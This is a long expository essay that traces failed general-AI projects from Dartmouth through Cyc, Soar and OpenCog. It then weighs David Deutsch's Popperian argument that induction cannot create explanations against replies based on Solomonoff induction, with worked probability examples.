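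### Dartmouth, 1956

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study artificial intelligence for two months. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can "be so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on language, abstraction, problem solving or self-improvement. They conceded that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

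The foundation gave about half the money. Ray Solomonoff's widow, Grace Solomonoff, reconstructs the summer from notes that he and others kept in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, but only John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. On a typical day, three to eight people came. McCarthy proposed chess as a joint project, but Minsky was firmly against it and most of the others were lukewarm. The group never found a common project.

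The most influential work came from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, who had begun it before they heard of the Dartmouth workshop. Their program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, and found its first proof in August 1956. It used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try, a method called heuristic search.

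Ray Solomonoff was the only workshop participant who worked entirely on probabilistic induction. He wrote 175 pages on it that summer and gave two talks. Privately, he said he had learned at the workshop "how poor most thought in this field is". He also asked McCarthy how to continue a long sequence of symbols that described events in the world. The next day, McCarthy asked him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that was printing exactly that sequence and was about to print the next symbol. McCarthy suggested that Solomonoff would bet on the computer being right. This idea helped lead Solomonoff to the theory of prediction on which AIXI is based.

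### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist could only do logic. In 1957, Newell, Shaw and Simon began the General Problem Solver (GPS), which separated its problem-solving method from the description of any particular problem. They also wanted it to model human thought, so they recorded people talking aloud as they worked on puzzles and copied the strategy these people described.

That strategy was means-ends analysis. The program compares the present state with the goal, picks the most important difference, and selects an action (an "operator") that reduces it. If the operator can't be applied yet, the program sets a new goal of making it applicable and repeats the process. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) illustrates this with a traveller who wants to get from a university in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. Filling in the smaller steps gives the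 following trace.

| Goal | Main difference | Operator | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in Menlo Park | More than 2,000 miles | Take a flight | Not at the airport, no ticket |
| Be at the airport | Several miles | Take a cab | Still inside the building |
| Be outside | A few yards | Walk | Nothing |
| Have a ticket | No ticket | Buy one | Nothing |

The traveller walks out, takes the cab, buys the ticket and flies. The program then compares the new state with the goal, finds that the traveller is still some miles away, and selects another cab. It never evaluates taking a ship or walking to California. If ten actions were available at each point, there would be 100,000 possible five-step plans, and means-ends analysis avoids nearly all of them.

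In this example, the programmer had to decide that location and tickets mattered and the traveller's shoes did not, list the operators, and specify which differences each one reduced. Laird and Rosenbloom, who later worked with Newell, note that GPS never addressed how to find the right description of a problem. Its subroutines also tended to go deeper and deeper into a subproblem without taking the whole problem into account. Some puzzles need a move that looks like a step backwards, such as rowing people back across a river. A program that always reduces the difference will stall on these puzzles unless its designer has described the differences cleverly.

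Ernst and Newell (1967), in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, examined how to describe problems to the program. Their 1969 book reported on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, simple integration and the completion of letter series. The program was general for its time, but all the tasks were small and formal, and each needed its own careful description. Newell turned to other work after about a decade.

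Means-ends analysis became a standard part of automated planning. GPS's failings also led Newell and Simon to production systems, programs made of many independent if-then rules that apply whenever their conditions hold. Newell lectured on these at Stanford in 1967, and two of his listeners, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum, used such rules in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. DENDRAL was the first of the "expert systems" that dominated commercial AI in the 1980s.

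### What Simon and Minsky forecast

Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Minsky, only slightly more cautious, predicted in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

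Simon's deadline passed in 1985. By then expert systems could configure computers and interpret some laboratory data, but no machine could do the work of a cleaner, a nurse or a junior clerk. The generation Minsky had allowed ended in the 1990s, and in 2003 he told *Wired* magazine that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 39 years after that prediction, in 1997.

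The two men had built some of the best programs of the period, and they extrapolated from rapid early progress on problems that people find hard, such as logic and chess. Those problems have exact rules and need little knowledge of the world, so progress on them was a poor guide to how fast other problems would be solved.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that learned to recognise things instead of following pre-written rules, and the US Navy funded his work. In July 1958, after a demonstration on an ordinary computer, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would eventually walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The Navy expected the first one to take about a year and cost $100,000.

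Rosenblatt's machine, the Mark I Perceptron, had a grid of 400 light sensors connected to a layer of units with adjustable weights. Each unit multiplied its inputs by their weights, added up the results and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. When an answer was wrong, the machine changed the weights of the active inputs slightly to reduce the error. If some setting of the weights gives the right answer on every example, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections. The Mark I learned to tell simple shapes and letters apart.

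The condition in that theorem is severe. Suppose a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, and no amount of training can find weights and a threshold that prevent this.

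Minsky and Seymour Papert generalised such results in *Perceptrons* (1969). For example, a machine with one adjustable layer can tell whether the number of black dots in a picture is odd or even only if at least one unit takes input from every dot. Researchers knew that adding a second adjustable layer solves the two-input problem, but they had no good method for training the lower layer. Minsky and Papert guessed that layered versions would prove sterile. Funding for neural networks was already falling, and historians disagree about how much the book added to the decline.

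In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training layered networks. Deep learning now uses the same basic operation as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear step. By that measure, the perceptron has had a more lasting influence than any other project in this period, though Rosenblatt died in 1971, before these developments.

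### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, unsure whether to keep funding AI, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outside opinion. His *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973) divided the field into three parts. He approved of two, advanced automation for particular industrial tasks and computer models of the brain. He was disappointed by the third, the building of general-purpose robots and problem solvers, which was supposed to connect the other two.

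Lighthill's main technical criticism was combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step and the solution is ten steps away, there are 10^10 sequences to check, which takes just under three hours at a million per second. At the same speed, finding a solution twenty steps away would take about three million years. A machine a million times faster could search only sixteen steps ahead, instead of ten, in the original three hours. Programs therefore did well on toy problems but failed abruptly on slightly larger ones, unless someone gave them knowledge specific to the task. Lighthill thought that this knowledge deserved most of the credit for the successes.

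McCarthy replied in a review the following year that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right, separate from both industrial uses and the brain. His complaint about the categories was fair, but it did not answer Lighthill's criticism about scale. AI researchers already knew of this problem. The Dartmouth proposal had pointed out that trying all possible answers in order is inefficient. At the workshop in 1956, the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby had described his homeostat, an adaptive machine. According to notes taken that day, its solution time rose exponentially with the number of its units.

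The council cut its support, and for most of the next decade British AI survived at only a few universities. Edinburgh's robot Freddy, which could pick toy parts from a heap and assemble them, lost its funding soon after it first worked. American funding also became more restricted. Grace Solomonoff recounts that Congress passed an amendment in 1969 requiring research funded by the Defense Department's research agency, later called DARPA, to relate directly to a specific military function.

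### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American response

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would hold conversations, translate, and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Its designers chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine deduces the answers. They therefore measured speed in logical inferences per second. Computers of the time performed perhaps 100,000, and the programme aimed for between 100 million and a billion by linking many processors.

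The ministry spent over 50 billion yen, roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. The engineers built working parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and the fastest reached the low end of the target range. But the machines did not converse or translate as planned. They could deduce faster, but they still needed facts to deduce from, and nobody had an efficient way to collect them. Ordinary workstations were also improving so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy a special machine. The ministry gave the software away in 1992. The project left a generation of trained computer scientists and a body of work on parallel and constraint programming.

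The programme alarmed other governments. In 1983, DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes as a ten-year, billion-dollar attempt to achieve machine intelligence. DARPA planned it as a pyramid. Better chips and parallel computers at the bottom would support advances in vision, speech and expert systems, which in turn would support three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy.

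DARPA's self-driving vehicle is an example of how the plan went wrong. In 1985 it followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace, and two years later it reached about 20 kilometres per hour on the same test site. But changing light and shadows on the road caused errors, and each improvement needed new hand-tuning. The vision research that the demonstrations depended on could not advance fast enough to meet their fixed dates. DARPA ended the vehicle project in the late 1980s and moved much of the money to high-performance computing.

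Some of the parts did well. Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab, a sister project, trained a small neural network to steer by imitating a human driver, and later driverless cars descend from this work. Statistical models trained on recordings also greatly improved speech recognition. In both cases, the researchers replaced hand-written rules with parameters fitted to data.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat believed that expert systems failed outside their specialities because they had no common sense. He liked to say that a medical program told about a rusty old car might diagnose measles. He thought no short list of principles would fix this, and that somebody would have to write down the millions of things everyone knows, such as that a person can't be in two cities at once and that dead people don't buy groceries.

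Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium that American companies had formed in Texas partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. He turned Cyc into a company, Cycorp, in 1994. Its staff write facts and rules in a formal language based on logic and group them into thousands of contexts, so that "vampires exist" can be true in fiction but not in zoology. Special-purpose reasoning programs then draw conclusions from these facts and rules. Lenat expected the hand-coding to be temporary, because Cyc would learn the rest by reading once it had enough knowledge to understand ordinary text.

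In 1986, Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. The most thorough recent retrospective, Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), puts the total after four decades at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Assertions and rules are only loosely comparable, since many assertions are simple facts, but the labour came to nearly six times the estimate. Liu concludes that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity, the point at which it could learn by reading instead of having people enter knowledge by hand.

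Outside tests of Cyc are rare because Cycorp kept most of the system private. One was Project Halo, a 2003 pilot study in which Cycorp and two other teams each encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, then tested their systems on questions from an American exam for advanced school pupils. The encoding cost about $10,000 a page, and all three systems performed at about the level of a passing student.

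Lenat never accepted that the approach had failed. In a paper published in 2023, the year he died, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that systems like Cyc could make language models more trustworthy by checking their reasoning. Cycorp had paying customers throughout, including hospitals and government agencies, and continued after his death. It did respectably as a software company but did not achieve the project's original aim of a system that learned for itself.

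### Soar and the cognitive architectures

In 1975 Newell's group at Carnegie Mellon asked whether anyone could build and maintain a production system with tens of thousands of rules. They decided that the only way was to have the system learn everything from instruction, instead of writing the rules one by one. Newell called the project "a first-class failure". None of the group's programs could take general instructions, and none grew to a reasonable size.

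The project's by-products were still very successful. Laird and Rosenbloom recount that its rule language became one of the most widely used of its kind. John McDermott then used the language to write R1, also called XCON, which checked and completed customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. R1 was one of the first AI programs in daily commercial use.

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom began Soar in the early 1980s as a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms for memory, decision and learning meant to serve for any task. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules and its description of the current situation in a working memory. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an "impasse" and treats the choice as a problem to solve by search. It then stores a new rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the answer, so that the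 same impasse doesn't occur again. Newell and his colleagues called this chunking.

Suppose the traveller in Pittsburgh has to choose between a bus and a cab, and Soar has no rule for preferring either. Soar simulates both options, finds that the traveller would miss the flight by taking the bus, and stores a rule to take the cab whenever time is that short. It can then make the same decision immediately next time. This process, called chunking, only stores conclusions that Soar could already work out, so it cannot supply missing facts such as the bus timetable.

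Soar's best-known application, TacAir-Soar, flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise in 1997. It carried out hundreds of missions over two days and behaved realistically enough for training. Its developers wrote over 5,000 rules about air combat, which Soar could not use for unrelated tasks such as driving a truck. Laird's group later added other kinds of memory and learning from reward. Soar is still used as a research tool and has produced many results in psychology. Newell had hoped for a unified theory of the mind, and Soar is still one of the few systems that attempt one.

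### The self-described AGI projects of the 2000s

In the 2000s, a small group of researchers who still aimed at human-level machines adopted the name artificial general intelligence, which Legg had suggested to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel had run a start-up called Webmind, which failed in 2001 along with much of the internet industry. He founded Novamente the same year and in 2008 released part of its code as the open-source project OpenCog.

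Goertzel thought that no single algorithm would be enough, so OpenCog combines several programs that work on a shared network. The network stores all the system's knowledge in nodes and links that carry estimates of truth and importance. One program draws uncertain inferences, another evolves small programs, and a third selects which nodes to process. Each was supposed to help when the others could not make progress, an effect Goertzel called cognitive synergy. For instance, if there were too many possible next steps in an inference, the attention program would narrow them down.

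In the best-known demonstrations, virtual dogs learned tricks such as fetching by imitating their owners' characters in an online world. The project had little money and depended on small grants, contract work, volunteers and students. Goertzel often said that proper funding would bring human-level AI within a decade or so. No experiment showed that the synergy appeared at scale, and because the project was so short of money, it is impossible to tell whether the design or the budget was at fault. Goertzel's collaborators have since begun to rewrite the system under the name Hyperon. The AGI conferences, which started as a series in 2008, have lasted better than any of the programs presented at the first one.

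Others in this small community included Pei Wang, whose system NARS starts from the assumption that knowledge and computing time are always insufficient.

The best counts of artificial general intelligence projects come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, and date from slightly after this period. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 45 active projects and called this a lower bound. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely and found 72 in 37 countries. They attribute most of the increase to the better search, since it identified 70 projects active in 2017. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, so nearly one in five had stopped.

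Private companies ran about half of the 72 projects, and universities were the next largest group. Most projects were small or medium-sized. The largest had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest, and the four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain. The list includes Cyc, Soar, OpenCog and NARS as active projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found many groups that claimed to be working on AGI but showed no other sign of it, and counted these separately. The claim that "hundreds of AGI projects have failed" therefore probably includes some that never began.

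### Recurring causes of failure

Combinatorial explosion was the main obstacle in the early decades. Heuristics delayed it, and good ones delayed it considerably, but someone who understood the task had to supply them. Each attempt to avoid search therefore created a need for knowledge about the task.

Hand-coded knowledge failed to grow by itself. Newell's group saw this in the 1970s, and Lenat explicitly planned for it, but neither found the point at which a system has enough knowledge to learn on its own. Adding a fact did not get easier as the store grew. If anything it got harder, because a new rule could conflict with more old ones. The physicist David Deutsch attributes the failures to a mistaken theory of how knowledge arises.

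Demonstrations were also a poor guide to which methods would scale. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, observed that AI advances largely by tackling one task after another, first crudely and then with successive refinements. Sponsors like this approach because they can see results, but a refinement for chess or for one stretch of road may be useless elsewhere. Ray Solomonoff had objected to this approach at Dartmouth. Most of his colleagues went deep into one problem, but he wanted to work lightly on many and find out what they had in common. This gave him very little to show a sponsor.

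It is harder to judge how much the shortage of computing power and data mattered. Newell abandoned his favourite programming language because computers with 4,000 words of memory could not run it, and Rosenblatt had neither the processors nor the collections of labelled images that neural networks later needed. The Dartmouth proposal's claim that machine capacity was not the major obstacle looks wrong for these projects. But the Fifth Generation engineers in Japan got close to the speed they wanted and it did not help, and a faster computer would not have removed the need to enter Cyc's facts by hand.

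### How few of the projects were Bayesian

Almost none of these projects used Bayesian methods or algorithmic information theory. The Logic Theorist, GPS, the Fifth Generation machines, Cyc and the original Soar manipulated symbols according to rules. None assigned a prior to a set of hypotheses and updated it on data. Rosenblatt called the perceptron a "probabilistic model" in the title of his 1958 paper, but it learned by correcting errors and had no prior or posterior.

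Two projects were partial exceptions because they used probability theory. The speech recognisers that DARPA funded used Bayes' rule to combine the sound of an utterance with the probability of each sequence of words, and they were among the initiative's clearest successes. OpenCog's inference program also used probability theory, but it was one of several components and relied on many shortcuts. Neither system came close to a Bayesian mixture over all programs.

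The neglect was partly deliberate. McCarthy told the Dartmouth group that probabilistic methods would make the search space too large. Grace Solomonoff writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026) that her husband argued for probability in AI through the decades when it was unpopular. Probability regained its standing only in the late 1980s, largely through Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, and mostly in narrow applications such as diagnosis. Ray Solomonoff worked outside universities for much of his career and never had a project on the scale of Cyc. The 72 projects in the 2020 survey include AIXI and NNAISENSE, a company Schmidhuber co-founded in 2014. By 2012, AIXI's methods had not been tested on anything larger than the small games played by MC-AIXI-CTW.

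## The case that induction cannot produce explanations

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks general AI projects failed because their builders misunderstood how knowledge grows. He argued this in "Creative Blocks", an essay published in *Aeon Magazine* in October 2012. The *Guardian* ran an abridged version, and the Oxford Martin School (2012) reposted it. Hutter thought early researchers went wrong by using deduction when they needed induction. If Deutsch is right, relying on induction is also a mistake, and AIXI is the purest example of it.

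### Why Deutsch thinks the field made no progress

Deutsch is sure that general AI is possible. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical process in any detail. This property is called the universality of computation. The brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does. Deutsch also rejects the idea that brains rely on quantum computation or unknown physics. In his view, then, the laws of nature don't explain why the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He wrote that in 2012 nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been.

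Deutsch uses "AGI" to mean a person, a program that creates new explanations, and not just a system that can do most cognitive tasks. A program that lacked even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not qualify. Chess programs and chatbots do not count toward AGI on this definition, however good they become. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion of the essay on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Bayesian networks had been an important advance. Deutsch would presumably call them an advance in something other than AGI. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge creation and its risks* lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points of a talk he gave in Cambridge.

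The positive half of the argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people never derive theories from observations but guess them and then look for errors. No amount of data about the planets contains the idea of a force that acts across empty space, so somebody had to think of it before anyone could test it. Data can refute a theory but cannot prove one. Popper thought this held for all learning, including a child's, and Deutsch extends it to machines.

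Deutsch adds that prediction is only a small part of thinking. His 1997 book *The Fabric of Reality* describes an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given a design for a spaceship, it might predict that the ship will explode on launch, but it wouldn't provide a way to fix the design. An engineer who understands why the ship explodes can fix it instead of submitting design after design to the oracle. Solomonoff induction is very close to this oracle, although AIXI adds a planner that submits the designs itself.

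In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) applies the argument to Bayesian agents. Suppose someone watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and collect dry kindling. To copy the behaviour in a new setting, the watcher has to guess what the groove is for. Bayesian updating can adjust the odds of guesses the watcher already has, but it can't produce a new one. He argues that reward does not help either. Every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to moves that lead to a win, whereas a person can also decide to play for an amusing position or invent a different game.

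He also argues that nobody can specify in advance the right outputs of a program meant to find a new explanation of dark matter, as a programmer can for one that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, because anyone who could list the acceptable answers would already have the explanation. One LessWrong reader replied that a program could generate hypotheses at random and test each against existing measurements. Another compared this to a Go program that considers every possible sequence of moves.

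### Popper's case against probable theories

Deutsch told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that he accepts Bayes' theorem but rejects "Bayesian epistemology", the doctrine that knowledge grows as people raise their confidence in true theories and lower it in false ones. He denies that theories have probabilities.

Popper had an older argument that scientists should not aim for high probability. The more a theory claims, the more ways it can be wrong, and so the less probable it is. "Planets move in closed curves" is more probable than "planets move in ellipses", and "planets move" is more probable than either. A scientist who wanted only probable theories would therefore end up with theories that claim almost nothing.

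Solomonoff induction can answer this objection fairly easily, because its guarantee concerns log loss and vague theories do badly on log loss. A theory that spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 possible outcomes loses 10 bits on every observation, while a bold theory that assigns nearly all its probability to the right outcome loses almost nothing. The bold theory soon has more weight than the vague one, even if its program is much longer.

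In 1983, Popper and David Miller made a more technical attack, publishing a short proof in *Nature* that they took to show that inductive probability is impossible. Let h be a hypothesis and e some evidence. Logically, h is equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not e". The first follows from e. Popper and Miller treated the second as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence, and proved that learning e never raises its probability.

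For example, with the coin from the first section, which may have two heads, two tails or one of each, h is "the coin is double-headed" and e is "all four tosses were heads".

| Statement | Probability before the tosses | Probability after four heads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is double-headed | 0.333 | 0.941 | +0.608 |
| It is double-headed, or the tosses were all heads | 0.354 | 1 | +0.646 |
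| It is double-headed, or the tosses were not all heads | 0.979 | 0.941 | −0.038 |

The changes in the last two rows add up to the change in the first. All of the increase comes from the statement that the evidence logically implies, while the other statement becomes slightly less probable. In general, the other statement's probability changes by −(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e)), which cannot be positive. Deutsch concludes that evidence never supports the part of a theory that it does not imply. He told Walker that few people have absorbed the result because the original papers are so condensed, and that he and a colleague have spent several years trying to write a clearer version.

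Nobody disputes the arithmetic. The standard reply, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey made in *Nature* the following year, is that "h or not e" is a strange choice for the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. It was nearly certain before the tosses only because four heads in a row were unlikely, and seeing four heads ruled out that way for it to be true. Most people would say the claim about the fifth toss is the part that goes beyond the four observed heads. Seeing them raised the probability that the fifth toss is heads from 1/2 to 33/34. Popper and Miller would answer that this claim still overlaps logically with the evidence, which is correct by their definition. But a forecaster needs only the 33/34, and the Popper-Miller result does not affect Solomonoff's error bound, which is a theorem about such forecasts.

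### Calendars that begin with 19

In "Creative Blocks", Deutsch uses calendars as an example against induction. He had seen on thousands of consecutive occasions that the year began with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when it first began with 20. He expected the next year beginning with 19 to be 17,000 years away.

Suppose somebody checks the calendar every day from 1 January 1970 and records only whether the year begins with 19. By the end of 1999 the record covers 10,957 days, all of them 19s. Under a frequency rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has happened n times out of n will happen again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of another 19 the next day is therefore 10,958/10,959, and the probability of a change is less than one in ten thousand. More data makes this forecast worse, because each additional 19 lowers the probability given to the change that occurs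 on 1 January 2000.

A mixture over programs would do no better with this record. "19 forever" has a very short program, while "19 for 10,957 days, then 20" needs at least 13 more bits to encode the number 10,957. The program with the switch therefore starts out thousands of times less probable, and none of the data changes the ratio. This is hard to count as a flaw in the method, since a person who had seen nothing else would also bet on 19.

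People see the whole year, though. In this example, the mixture receives the years 1970 to 1999 in order and includes three programs, whose lengths are invented. The shortest, at 20 bits, prints 19 followed by two random digits. The second, at 30 bits, counts upwards in ordinary decimal. The third also counts upwards but keeps the first two digits at 19, so 1900 follows 1999. The instructions for this exception bring its length to 40 bits.

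The random program begins with the largest weight, but it gives each year a probability of only 1/100, so it gives the thirty years together a probability of 10^−60, or about 2^−199. The two counting programs predict every year with certainty. Multiplying each program's prior weight by the probability it gives the data leaves about 2^−219 for the random digits, 2^−30 for ordinary counting and 2^−40 for counting with the exception. The mixture therefore gives 2000 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 per cent, although no year in the data begins with 20.

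It can do this because the data already contain examples of carrying, such as 1979 to 1980 and 1989 to 1990. A program that carries at every digit needs fewer instructions than one that carries and then stops halfway. The ordinary counting program also gives the same gap as Deutsch, since the next year it prints that begins with 19 is 19000. One of the LessWrong readers made much the same reply without the arithmetic, and noted that Deutsch never mentions Solomonoff.

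The answer assumes that counting has a short description on the reference machine. Many programs written before 2000 stored only the last two digits of the year, and on a machine designed around that convention, 1900 would naturally follow 1999.

Unlike the counting program, Deutsch also had an explanation of why calendars count. People number the years by convention, and they keep the convention because changing it is a nuisance. France changed it in 1793 and began dating documents from Year II of the Republic. Someone who understands the convention knows what sort of event could interrupt it. A program fitted to a list of dates lacks this knowledge, but a mixture that also received newspapers and history books could in principle learn it. Another LessWrong commenter thought people do something similar, since nobody ever sees the digits in isolation.

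### Whether a program can be an explanation

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's method against the usual philosophical objections, including one about universal laws. Under Laplace's rule, after n black ravens, the chance that the next k are all black is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). This falls towards zero as k grows, so the law "all ravens are black" has probability zero however many black ravens have been seen. Popper held that universal laws always have zero probability. Under the universal prior, the law's probability starts above zero because the law has a short program, and it can approach one as evidence accumulates.

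Their broader defence is that the hypotheses are programs, and a program can express any theory that a computer can simulate. The discovery of Neptune shows what this might mean for explanation. In the 1840s, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had told them to look. A program that computes the positions of Uranus from the law of gravity could be extended in the same way. If adding another planet takes 200 bits and makes the results accurate enough to save 2 bits on each observation, the savings equal the added length after 100 observations. From then on, the mixture gives most of its weight to the longer program, which includes a planet that nobody has seen.

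Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, found a similar ability missing from the AI of the time. Elton contrasts systems that struggle outside their training data with scientific theories that predict entirely new phenomena. The contrast was fair to most neural networks of 2020, but it doesn't apply to the ideal predictor, which can represent such theories.

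Deutsch's criterion for a good explanation is that it is hard to vary without spoiling it. The Greeks explained winter by Persephone's yearly return to the underworld, and the story would work just as well if she left in a different month. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis can't be adjusted in this way, and it also implies that Australia has winter in July. The universal prior penalises the myth for a similar reason, because a story that fits any timing of the seasons needs extra bits to specify the timing that occurred. The two standards still differ, since the shortest program may be unreadable, and the mixture averages over a huge number of programs without singling out any of them as the reason. People who want to understand the world would not be satisfied with that, even if its forecasts were perfect.

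### Where new hypotheses come from

Deutsch objects that Bayesian updating cannot generate a new guess. This is true for a person who starts with three hypotheses about a coin, but Solomonoff induction includes every program from the start. General relativity, or at least a program that calculates its consequences, has some weight before any data arrive, so no new hypothesis has to be generated.

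That answer is mathematically correct but little help to anyone who wants a new theory. There are about 10^301 possible programs of up to 1,000 bits, and no machine will ever list them all. The theory gives a way to calculate how much to believe a hypothesis that somebody has already written down, but it doesn't give a way to write down a good one within a human lifetime. This part of Deutsch's criticism still stands after the calendar example and all the replies above.

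However, Popper didn't explain how conjectures arise either. He described how to criticise them and deliberately left their origin to psychology. Deutsch concedes that a better philosophy "will not, by itself, provide the answer". He suspects that a single idea is missing, because humans can create explanations and apes can't, even though human and chimpanzee DNA differ very little. A LessWrong reader pointed out a flaw in this argument. If intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three of them, the difference in DNA accounts only for the fourth, and a programmer would still have to build the other three.

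One LessWrong reader held that creativity is simply search, guided by experience of similar problems. Others answered that this is true but unhelpful, like defining sculpture as the search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. Deutsch accepts a version of the claim. In the 2019 essay he describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas too large to explore exhaustively. But he denies that the search has a fixed objective, since a thinker revises the aims along the way, and he says a stream of rewards from outside would be "poison" to such a mind.

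In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, which Walker hosted after the release of ChatGPT, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued against Deutsch that a system's goals are independent of its knowledge. People could therefore ask a very capable machine to find a new cure without it ever acquiring other goals. Deutsch replied that in 1900 nobody would have said that the way to generate unlimited electricity lay in the uranium atom. A machine whose builders had ruled out that topic, he argued, would never have found nuclear power. It would also have had to choose between steam, solar and chemical routes, which would have required values that it could change.

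The uranium example is a good argument against restricting what a machine may think about, but a weaker one against giving it a fixed final goal. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including those about uranium, and it can keep changing its intermediate aims while it pursues the same reward. Natural selection also counts against Deutsch. It is the only process known to have produced creative minds, and it did so by applying a crude external test, the number of surviving offspring.

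### Goertzel's answer

Ben Goertzel, the founder of OpenCog, replied to Deutsch in October 2012 with an essay called "The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet". He gave three reasons, none of which requires a new philosophy: computer hardware had been too weak, the field had received little money, and integrating many separate components into one working system was hard.

The hardware explanation has held up best, since the neural networks that advanced after 2012 needed far more computation than anyone had in the 1980s. The funding explanation is true of OpenCog but not of Japan's Fifth Generation or DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which had plenty of money. Integration looks less important than Goertzel expected. Training one large network on one task gave language models a wide range of skills, while his own design of cooperating components has had no comparable success. So he was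 probably right that engineering could take the field much further without a philosophical breakthrough, though he expected a different kind of engineering.

### What would change Deutsch's mind

Language models are hard to reconcile with Deutsch's 2019 claim that all the effort that had ever improved AI had gone into narrowing what the programs could think about. Training a language model on a single fixed objective, predicting the next piece of text, greatly widens what it can do. It can translate, write software and discuss Popper, although nobody specified any of these tasks separately.

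They did not change his view of AGI. In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch said he saw no sign of AGI yet, though he expected it to arrive one day. He was enthusiastic about AI as a tool and didn't want anyone to take ChatGPT away from him. But he held that a creative system cannot also be obedient, so he considered a machine that reliably does what its users ask to be the wrong kind of machine to be an AGI.

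In a public exchange on 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked David Deutsch whether a future model, GPT-8, would be an AGI if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how. "I think it would, yes," Deutsch answered, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. The model would also have to say why it had chosen that problem. His reason, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, is that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

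Deutsch concedes that the thinker could be a language model, so he does not hold that training on text rules out creativity. His condition is demanding, and others in the field set a similar one. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes an "Einstein test", in which a model has to rediscover relativity from the evidence Einstein had. Albergotti thinks today's models would probably fail. Like Deutsch, Hassabis believes an ingredient is missing, but he looks for it in models that understand the physical world, while Deutsch looks to the theory of knowledge.

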